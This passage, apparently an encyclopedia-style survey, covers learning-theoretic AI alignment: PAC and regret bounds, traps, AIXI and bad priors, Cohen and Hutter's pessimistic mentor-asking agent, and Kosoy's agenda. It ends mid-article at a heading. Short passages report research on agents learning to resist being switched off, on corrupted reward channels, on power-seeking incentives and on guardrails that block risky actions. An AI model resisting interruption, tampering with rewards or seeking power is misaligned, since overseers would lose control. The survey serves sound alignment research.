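# Learning-theoretic approaches to AI alignment and their reception among learning theorists

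## What learning theory proves and how it measures success

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies what a learner can infer from data, how fast, and with which algorithms. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what people want of them. Since the 2010s a small group of researchers has tried to base alignment on learning theory. They define mathematically what a well-behaved agent is, then try to prove that some algorithm meets the definition. Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 research agenda is the programme known as "learning-theoretic". Related work came from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and from the school of Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones.

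Most learning theorists did not adopt these programmes, but after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many began proving theorems about learning from human preferences, which is also a method of alignment. Understanding why they took up one subject and not the other requires knowing what kind of theorem learning theorists try to prove.

### Hypothesis classes and PAC guarantees

A hypothesis class is the set of possible rules or worlds among which a learner tries to find the true one. Suppose a fruit grower wants a machine to sort ripe berries from unripe ones by diameter, and believes that every berry above some cutoff is ripe. If the machine's gauge allows 1,000 cutoffs, the hypothesis class has 1,000 rules, one for each cutoff.

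The machine sees some correctly labeled berries and picks a cutoff that fits them. How many berries does it need? Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave this kind of question its modern form, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In the textbook version, found for example in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*, the learner chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε on fresh examples. The number of examples needed may depend only on ε and δ, not on the mix of berries or the true cutoff.

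The proof for a finite class is short. Call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of all berries. A bad rule fits m random examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,000 cutoffs, a 5% error tolerance and 99% confidence, 231 berries are enough. A finer gauge with a million cutoffs raises the number only to 369, because it grows with the logarithm of the class size.

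### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

When a sorting machine misjudges a berry, the next berry is unaffected. Alignment researchers care mostly about agents, whose actions can change the situations they face later, and learning theory uses different models for them.

The simplest setting is the bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions, no state carries over between rounds, and the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines. For example, a gambler might face two machines, one that pays out a coin in 60% of rounds and one that does so in 50%, without knowing which is which.

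A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a finite MDP by its states, its actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1, and the probability of moving to each state given the current state and action. For example, a delivery robot might have two states, "charged" and "flat". Working while charged earns one unit of reward but drains the battery one time in ten; recharging earns nothing and returns the robot to "charged". The robot's current action affects what it can do later, which never happens in a bandit.

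In both models, the usual score is regret, which is how much less reward a learner earns than a stated benchmark. The benchmark is usually the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the true environment. Each pull of the worse slot machine costs the gambler a tenth of a coin on average, so 200 such pulls add up to a regret of 20 coins.

Some regret is unavoidable, since the learner has to try things, so theorists ask how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows like the square root of T, the learner has lost 10 units after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 1,000 units after 1,000,000 rounds, or 0.001 per round. The total still rises, but the learner now plays almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. A learner that keeps losing 0.1 per round would also have lost 10 units after 100 rounds, but 100,000 after 1,000,000. Regret that grows more slowly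 than T is called "sublinear", and an algorithm that guarantees it is called, somewhat misleadingly, a "no-regret" algorithm.

The square root arises because a smaller gap between machines makes each wrong pull less harmful but takes more pulls to detect. If two machines' average payouts differ by Δ, the gambler needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to tell them apart, because the noise in an average of n pulls shrinks like 1/√n. Each wrong pull loses Δ on average, so the gambler loses about 1/Δ while finding out which machine is better. If Δ is too small to detect, the gambler may pick wrongly for the whole game, but then loses at most ΔT. The loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where it is about √T.

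Some papers replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ, which makes each round count γ times as much as the one before. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then takes the place of T, and a hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies makes the average regret per round tend to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

Sublinear regret does not by itself mean that a learner will be safe after a reasonable trial period, because the other factors in the bound can be very large. In *Optimistic Q-learning for Average Reward and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal and Agrawal (2025) prove a regret bound for tasks in episodes of H rounds, with S states and A actions, that grows like H⁶·S·√(AT) over T rounds. For a small problem with H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound drops below T, the most that any learner could lose, only after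 about 200 trillion rounds. Algorithms designed only for episodic tasks have far smaller factors, and much of the field's work goes into reducing them.

### When the truth lies outside the class

The berry calculation assumed the realizable case, in which the hypothesis class contains a perfect cutoff. No cutoff is perfect for real berries, because some large ones are unripe. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires only that the learner's error come within ε of the error of the best rule in the class, however poor that rule may be. It takes more data because a single mistake no longer rules out a cutoff, so the learner has to estimate error rates. The standard bound becomes 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². For 1,000 cutoffs and the same ε and δ, the requirement rises from 231 berries to 9,765.

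A wrong hypothesis class is a bigger problem for agents than for prediction, where its effect on the loss is known. The expository essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of an agent in a nonrealizable environment, meaning one outside its hypothesis class. The class contains only bandits, and one of the two actions is always worse than the other. The agent's policy plays the worse action as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better action when the pattern first breaks. In any bandit the pattern breaks after a couple of rounds on average, so the policy has very little regret everywhere in the class. But in an environment where the observations alternate forever, the policy never switches to the better action.

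The example feels contrived, as the essay acknowledges, and it is hard to see why anyone's training process would produce this policy. But it shows that low regret inside a class need not carry over to worlds outside it. Enlarging the class doesn't solve the problem, because one can make the bad behaviour depend on another regular sequence that no member of the larger class predicts. The problem is especially relevant to alignment researchers because no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later responded with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions that represent beliefs too vague for a single distribution.

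### Few samples and feasible running time

This section has so far considered only how much data an algorithm needs. An algorithm is statistically efficient if it needs few samples, and computationally efficient if its running time is feasible. Theorists usually call a running time feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An algorithm can be very efficient in one sense and very inefficient in the other.

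With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 rules (about a million trillion trillion) of the form "positive if an odd number of the features on this list are present", one for each possible list. By the formula above, 1,479 examples suffice for 5% error and 99% confidence. But a computer testing the rules one by one, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. This class has a shortcut, because each example amounts to a linear equation in zeros and ones, and school algebra solves the system almost at once. For many classes nobody knows a shortcut, and for some, theorists have proved that a shortcut would also break widely used cryptography.

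Valiant's definition of learning requires a feasible running time, but much later theory drops this requirement. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2025), in *Computable Learning of Natural Hypothesis Classes*, place computable learning between statistical learning theory, which puts no computational requirement on the learner, and efficient PAC learning. A purely statistical theorem can be true and deep even if no machine could run the learner it describes. The same is true of results about the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that does best on average under a given prior over environments. Finding that policy is usually intractable, so theorists prefer statements that hold for every policy with low regret.

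### The trap argument

If the delivery robot had no charger, it would never earn anything again once its battery went flat. A flat battery would then be a trap, meaning a state from which lost long-term reward can never be recovered. Regret bounds fail when traps are possible, which can be proved using only two worlds.

In world A, choosing action 1 in the first round leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and choosing action 2 leads to a reward of 0. In world B the rewards are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its expected regret after T rounds is (1 − p)T in world A and pT in world B. These add up to T, so in at least one world the expected regret is T/2 or more, and the average per round does not shrink as T grows. More computing power does not help, and neither does more data, because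 the data arrive after the first action has already determined all later rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Kosoy had used a close variant six years earlier.

Learning theory usually deals with irreversible mistakes in one of two ways. One is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to a starting state after each, so that no mistake affects later episodes. The other is to assume that the environment is recoverable, as bandit problems are by construction. For example, a proof may assume a "communicating" MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

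Some definitions of regret also assume recoverability, though less visibly. Some papers compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state, even if earlier errors led it there. By that standard, as Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent in Hell is doing fine, since all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind, over sufficiently general classes, explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

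These assumptions are harmless in a game or a simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are surgery, rescue work and spacecraft control, in cases where no simulation is realistic enough to train in. Plaut and colleagues go further, writing that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or tacitly, that the agent can recover from any error. That is a sweeping claim about a large literature, and they have a rival approach to offer, but their survey of earlier regret bounds for MDPs supports it for that part of the field. They and Kosoy favour letting the agent ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in its place.

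Regret bounds are the clearest example of what alignment researchers wanted from learning theory. A regret bound covers every environment in a stated class, including ones nobody has tried, whereas testing covers only the situations the testers thought of. The bound's assumptions are also explicit, so anyone can dispute them. Proving such a bound for a class broad enough to resemble the real world, including its traps, would give people a reason to trust an agent before its release. But regret takes the reward as given, and low regret on a badly chosen reward is not reassuring. A guarantee of alignment therefore also needs an account of how the agent gets the right goals.

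### Where theorists publish, and what counts there

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the two that specialize in learning theory are COLT (the Conference on Learning Theory) and ALT (Algorithmic Learning Theory). Both are small; PMLR's *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026), the volume for that summer's COLT, contains about 190 papers. NeurIPS and ICML are the big general machine learning conferences, where theory is a minority interest. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of its 24,661 submissions. Its call for papers lists theory as one of ten topics and puts safety under another, "trustworthy machine learning".

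At COLT, a contribution is primarily a theorem. COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires full proofs and treats experiments as optional support, and reviewers judge contribution, novelty and significance mainly from the first twelve pages. Titles in the 2026 volume refer to "tight" sample complexity, "optimal" regret, and a gap between what information allows and what computation allows. Elegance also matters. COLT's *Call for Open Problems* asks for problems that are "beautiful, important, and well-formulated", and ALT's *Call for Papers* offers a prize for an elegant paper.

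The general conferences have recently spelled out their own standards for theory. NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors label a submission as a theory paper and tells reviewers not to penalise such a paper for lacking experiments. Reviewers may credit a new mathematical framework as well as progress on an established problem, but they weigh a paper's assumptions against the norms of the existing literature. ICML counts removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem as a form of originality. A newcomer with an unfamiliar framework can satisfy these rules, but improving a bound that the reviewers already know is easier.

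None of this excludes alignment work. ALT listed AI safety and alignment among its topics for both 2026 and 2027. COLT's list doesn't include them, but its proceedings included a paper by Appel and Kosoy in 2025 and one by Kosoy alone in 2026. These rules are recent, so they are weak evidence of how a reviewer in 2018 would have received the same work.

Here, a "mainstream learning theorist" is a researcher who publishes mainly at theory venues such as COLT and ALT, or on theory at NeurIPS, at ICML or in statistics journals, and who did not enter the field through alignment. The label is not a judgment of quality. A result has "uptake" when people outside the group that produced it cite it for its content, extend it, teach it or fund work on it. Acceptance at COLT alone therefore doesn't count as uptake, nor does a citation by the author's collaborators.

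## Safety theorems from Marcus Hutter's school of universal artificial intelligence

Most regret bounds assume that there are no traps. Marcus Hutter and his students instead studied agents that may face any environment a computer could simulate, including ones with traps. As a result, their theorems mostly describe what an agent does in the limit, but not how long it takes to reach that behavior.

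### AIXI and the choice of prior

At each step, AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

AIXI gives each environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight. After every step, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that this environment gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one (Bayes' rule). Its forecast ξ is the weighted average of all the environments' forecasts:

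ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming it also acts optimally afterwards. Hutter's school uses this uncomputable procedure as an ideal to compare practical agents against.

The length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine). This hardly matters for prediction, because switching languages changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (COLT 2015) that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

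Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It uses any computable policy π, such as "always play the worse slot machine", and a small number ε. The prior mixes ξ with an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment gets weight 1/(1 + ε), and ξ gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the agent starts out 91% sure that deviating will end all reward. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, whereas following π is worth more than 0.1 as long as ξ predicts that much from it. The agent therefore plays the worse machine, which pays 0.5 per round on average. It never finds out that it was wrong, because the two environments make identical predictions until it deviates.

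Leike and Hutter call such a prior unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. One could require that translating programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine add only a few bits. But the machine behind such a prior can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.1, translating the reference machine's programs adds at most four bits, and translating in the other direction adds few bits if π is simple to describe. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

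A second construction, the "indifference prior", makes every policy optimal for an agent that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. The machine reads m random bits before running a program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, as in a one-time pad. The agent's observations are then statistically independent of its actions, so no action looks better than another.

These results undermined most of the senses in which AIXI had seemed optimal. AIXI maximises Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is average reward over all computable environments weighted by simplicity, but only if the score and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. On a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy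 is Pareto optimal. For any rival to a given policy, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also gives a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

The underlying problem is a lack of exploration. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its actions, but it need not learn about actions it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends the school's own remedy of adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent using this method draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

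### Asymptotic optimality and its dangers

With enough exploration, an agent can be asymptotically optimal. It is strongly so if the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in a given class. It is weakly so if only the average gap over time tends to zero, so it may keep exploring at ever longer intervals. Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced both definitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). They proved that in the class of all deterministic computable environments, no computable agent meets either definition, and no agent at all meets the strong definition under reasonable ways of discounting.

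The second result applies only to agents that never act at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) got around it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent that explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. With a bounded planning horizon, this agent achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

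Asymptotic optimality is not a good safety property. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs optimally "from its position", so falling into a trap does not count against it, as with some definitions of regret. The agent may also have to try actions that it considers very dangerous, since one of them might lead to a higher reward. Michael Cohen and Hutter concluded that asymptotic optimality rules out safe behaviour, and looked for a weaker target that an agent could reach without testing everything itself.

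### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also at COLT, proposed an agent that assumes the worst and asks for help. It has a countable class of world-models and a countable class of models of its mentor, each with prior weights that it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current weight and keeps the likeliest ones until their total weight exceeds a fixed share β.
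2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of the kept models predicts. It picks the policy for which this worst case is best, and calls the result the pessimistic value, Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and computes the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It also draws a random positive number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy from step 2.

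Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or a shortcut it has never tried. It has four world-models, and values run from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Weight | Value of shortcut | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the shortcut is clear | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B: the shortcut is bumpy | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C: the shortcut ends in a stairwell | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D: the usual route is about to collapse | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

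An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four models and takes the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.77, against 0.49 for the usual route. At β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent keeps models A and B, whose weights add up to 0.9. The shortcut's worst case is then 0.7, so the agent also takes the shortcut. At β = 0.95, A and B are no longer enough, so it adds C. The shortcut's worst case falls to 0, and the agent stays on the usual route. At β = 0.99, it keeps all four models. Both routes now have a worst case of 0, so it asks the mentor.

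The robot may also ask at β = 0.95, where Y = 0.5. Suppose it is sure that its mentor would take the shortcut. If it draws model A, then X = 0.9, and it asks if Z is below 0.4, which happens one time in five. Across all four models, the chance of asking is 15%. If the mentor then takes the shortcut and there is no stairwell, C is ruled out. Provided the trip did not change the relative weights of the other models, A and B now have 98% of the total weight, and next time the robot takes the shortcut by itself.

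### What the guarantees cover

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of this agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. They also prove that, for a large class of possible events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before.

The proof of the first result uses the fact that every world-model that keeps substantial weight eventually becomes accurate about whatever the agent keeps doing. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep asking the mentor with a probability that does not shrink to zero. It would then learn what the mentor's policy achieves, so its own worst-case planning would have to do at least as well. The second result follows because the agent asks only when the mentor might do much better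 than the pessimistic value.

The first result compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, which may already be a trap. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the third result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem.

Its proof puts the idea behind the dogmatic prior to good use. Let μ be the true environment and E an event nobody wants, such as a fire. Let μ_E be a copy of μ in which rewards are zero forever once E has happened. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights cannot change. The weight on the truth is also unlikely ever to fall far, since the probability that it drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably keeps μ_E among its models for its whole life. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst case of zero, so the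 agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the copy. Nobody has to define E for the agent, or even think of it in advance, which is the theorem's great attraction.

The formula also implies that the theorem may require extreme pessimism. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise the weight on the true environment. But it cannot change the ratio of the weight on μ_E to the weight on μ. Under a simplicity prior, if describing E takes 100 extra bits, that ratio is about 2^(−100). Even an agent that is almost certain of the true environment would then need a β within about 10^(−32) of 1 to get a 99% guarantee. The agent might well behave safely at a lower β, but the theorem would not guarantee it. An agent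 this pessimistic must also take some very strange hypotheses seriously, and the second result puts no limit on how long it will keep asking for help.

The theorems also assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy belong to the agent's classes, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. For the safety theorem, the world-models must include everything within some bound on computing time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within that bound. The mentor may still cause E, so the theorem is reassuring only if the mentor is careful. It also gives no protection against harms that have already happened once.

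A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor instead of just imitating it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them with a fair coin toss. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1. Cohen and Hutter expect pessimistic agents to outperform human mentors in complex settings too, but give only an informal argument for this.

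They acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, and they offer it as inspiration for approximations. Its performance results hold only in the limit, whereas Kosoy's bound from the year before gives a rate for a finite set of MDPs.

### Related results from the school

Other members of the school studied how a reward maximiser might interfere with its operators or its rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, presented at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined whether an agent will learn to avoid being switched off. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does not learn to resist or seek interruption under their definition, and that some other agents can be modified to have the same property. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, presented in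 2017 at IJCAI, a general AI conference, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Standard methods do badly in this setting even under strong simplifying assumptions. Richer data can sometimes solve the problem, and randomising the agent's choices can reduce it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the incentive to seek power in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019, published at AAAI 2020). Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, so it gains nothing from influence over the outside world. A human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so this probability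 falls towards zero, and the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The paper also gives a formal argument, under a further assumption, that the agent probably ends up indifferent to outside power. The algorithm would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

The result closest to something one can run is about imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022) adapts pessimism to an agent that copies a demonstrator. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help. The main theorem limits how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would have been unlikely under the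 demonstrator. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with three fussy clients, the imitator started with about half a million models. It asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, in roughly 12,000 restaurant recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs.

More recent work returns to AIXI itself, which treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it models. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse a variant that also predicts its own actions. They prove that for some sequences of actions, this variant never learns an environment that repeats the last action back. A standard correction to its probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. The failure may never occur in practice, though, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and the agent might never choose them itself. *Value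 Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, and one can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance instead, which leads them to use credal sets and cite Appel and Kosoy.

### Who used the results

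*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is the most prominent paper to build on the school's safety theorems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had no part in Hutter's programme. The paper replaces the pessimistic agent with a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

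The guardrail keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all more likely ones. In the robot example, C has 0.08 out of 0.98, or about 8%, so the guardrail keeps it at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. Their proof uses a variant of a theorem from the imitation paper. They suggest that a mentor like the pessimistic agent's might remedy excessive caution.

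They also tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that "explodes" if a reward is too high. With small α, it rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but earned little reward. At intermediate settings, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all theories. A toy experiment can't settle much, but this one shows that a valid worst-case bound may not be useful.

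The paper shows that a leading researcher from outside the school found the ideas worth developing, though this is hardly independent uptake, since Cohen is one of its three joint first authors. Within the alignment community, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already built a version of AIXI that can reason about environments containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider that approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

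Two of Hutter's former students became influential elsewhere. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper that applied learning from human preferences to deep reinforcement learning, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Lattimore became a mainstream learning theorist and a leading expert on bandits, and wrote the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) with Csaba Szepesvári. But both men are best known for work that does not depend on theorems about AIXI, so their careers are poor evidence that other researchers have taken up those theorems.

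COLT accepted papers from this school in 2015 and 2020, which shows that theorists were willing to judge the work by their usual standards. Cases where they then extended it are much harder to find. The clearest follow-up without a co-author from the school is *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST. All earlier agents with optimality proofs in this setting, including AIXI, modelled their environment. Kim and Lee's agent instead predicts its future reward directly, as many practical algorithms do. They prove that it can get arbitrarily close to strong asymptotic optimality if its hypothesis class contains the truth about its own returns. Their paper extends the school's work on optimality, a property that Cohen and Hutter had found to be incompatible with safety.

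## The problems set by Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but she uses it mainly as a source of open problems. She worked as a software engineer until papers by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber drew her to the mathematics of general AI. In 2018 she set out a programme for a general theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Her updated statement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), organises the programme around AIXI's faults. It was partly meant to recruit researchers. Kosoy argued that many people could work on the problems in parallel, and the nonprofit ALTER had announced a prize for work on them.

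In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. AIXI has a formal counterpart for each of these features, but it falls short as a theory of agents in several ways.

### What AIXI leaves unsolved

Limiting the running time of the programs in AIXI's prior makes the agent computable, but it is usually still far too slow. Theorists have fast algorithms for some narrower priors, such as those over MDPs with few states. Kosoy objects that these priors exclude traps, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and can't describe anything like the real world. A room with 100 lamps, each on or off, has 2^100 states. She wants a "frugal" prior that is rich enough for the real world but contains only hypotheses for which a computer can find a good policy. In a later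 note she said the problem was still very much open.

AIXI also lacks guarantees for the world it is actually in, because a high average over all the environments in its prior doesn't imply good performance in that one. Kosoy wants a "frequentist" guarantee, such as a regret bound, which holds in every environment of a class. She sees human evolution as a hint that this is possible, since it selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions but produced a species that can design rockets. The hint is weak, because rockets also took thousands of years of accumulated culture.

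Traps rule out a regret bound for the class of all computable environments, as the two-world argument showed. Kosoy's first response was a theorem about agents that can delegate to a human. Nonrealizability is a problem even without traps. Theorists understand it much less well for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, than for prediction.

Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version of AIXI avoids this with a reflective oracle. Kosoy points out that all the agents must use the same oracle, so someone would have to coordinate their designs in advance. She and Appel use credal sets instead.

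### The password game

Suppose that one simply assumes traps away, so that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Let D, the diameter, be the longest expected time such a trip takes if the agent knows the way. One might hope that environments with short descriptions are quick to learn, with regret after T rounds of at most

C · K^α · D^β · T^γ, with γ < 1,

where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The hope is reasonable, because K measures how much there is to learn. For bandits, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that regret grows with the square root of a similar quantity, the entropy of the prior. But Kosoy refutes it with the example of a terminal that has an n-bit password.

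At each step the agent enters a 0 or a 1. After n digits, a wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as it stays. No other state gives any reward. There are no traps, since a wrong guess only loses the agent time. The environment's description is short because it needs only the n digits and a fixed program for the rules. An agent that knows the password can get between any two states in about 2n steps. K and D therefore grow only in proportion to n. But each wrong guess rules out just one of 2^n possible passwords, so an agent that doesn't know the password needs about 2^n/2 attempts on average.

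For a 40-bit password, that is about 550 billion attempts. After T = 2^40 rounds, or 1.1 trillion, the agent has had time for only 2^40/40 attempts, so its chance of having found the password is at most 1 in 40. Averaged over all passwords, its regret is at least 1.07 trillion. Ignoring the fixed program, and with C = α = β = 1 and γ = 1/2, the hoped-for bound would limit regret to 40 × 80 × 2^20, or about 3.4 billion. With larger constants, the same contradiction would appear at a longer password, because at T = 2^n the regret grows like 2^n, whereas the bound grows like a power of n times 2^(γn), which is eventually much smaller.

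Kosoy argues that the password is pure noise, which can be inferred only by brute force, so a sensible standard would not expect an agent to learn it quickly. She proposes splitting an environment's description into a structured part and a random part, with the bound depending differently on each. This is a suggested form for a theorem and has not yet been proved.

The same difficulty arises in mainstream work on "regular decision processes", in which the agent has to work out the state from its history. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo assume that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. This excludes environments that require a long password, since a random agent guesses an n-bit password only once in 2^n attempts on average. Kosoy considers the assumption an interesting start but clearly not general enough.

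### Goals, viewpoints and recognising agents

Kosoy wants a theory in which an agent's goals can refer directly to things it doesn't observe. AIXI's reward is something it observes, but people also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. One way to include such things is to score each sequence of observations by the average outcome across the worlds that fit it. But suppose a clinic reports no cases, and the agent thinks it equally likely that everyone is well and that the clinic has stopped testing. The report gets the same middling score in both worlds, so a guarantee about this score ensures little about the world in which people are ill. Scoring observations also makes it hard to define aligned goals for two agents, because each agent's goals concern only its own observations.

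AIXI also measures simplicity in an odd way. Physicists call a theory simple if it has short equations for particles or fields. AIXI has to predict its own inputs, so its hypotheses need the physics plus complicated bridge rules that translate the physics into, say, camera pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over the camera. The agent might then consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. To a physicist this is absurd, because a fundamental law would have to mention one particular camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short condition on the agent's inputs, so the agent gives this hypothesis almost as much weight as ordinary physics.

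A theory of agents should also help people recognise agents and work out their goals. An AI would need this ability to learn human values, and researchers would need it to detect agents that arise by accident in training. This is difficult because anything can be described as having a goal. A rock, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving as it does. Kosoy's proposed measure credits a system for how well it pursues a goal and subtracts the complexity of the goal and beliefs ascribed to it. The rock's goal then scores about zero, because specifying it takes as many bits as specifying the behaviour it explains.

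Kosoy conjectured that if the same AIXI-like policy is optimal for two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain sense. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader's question led her to concede that this was "obviously false" as stated. Changing a goal only for situations that the agent always avoids can leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

### Stating the guarantee first

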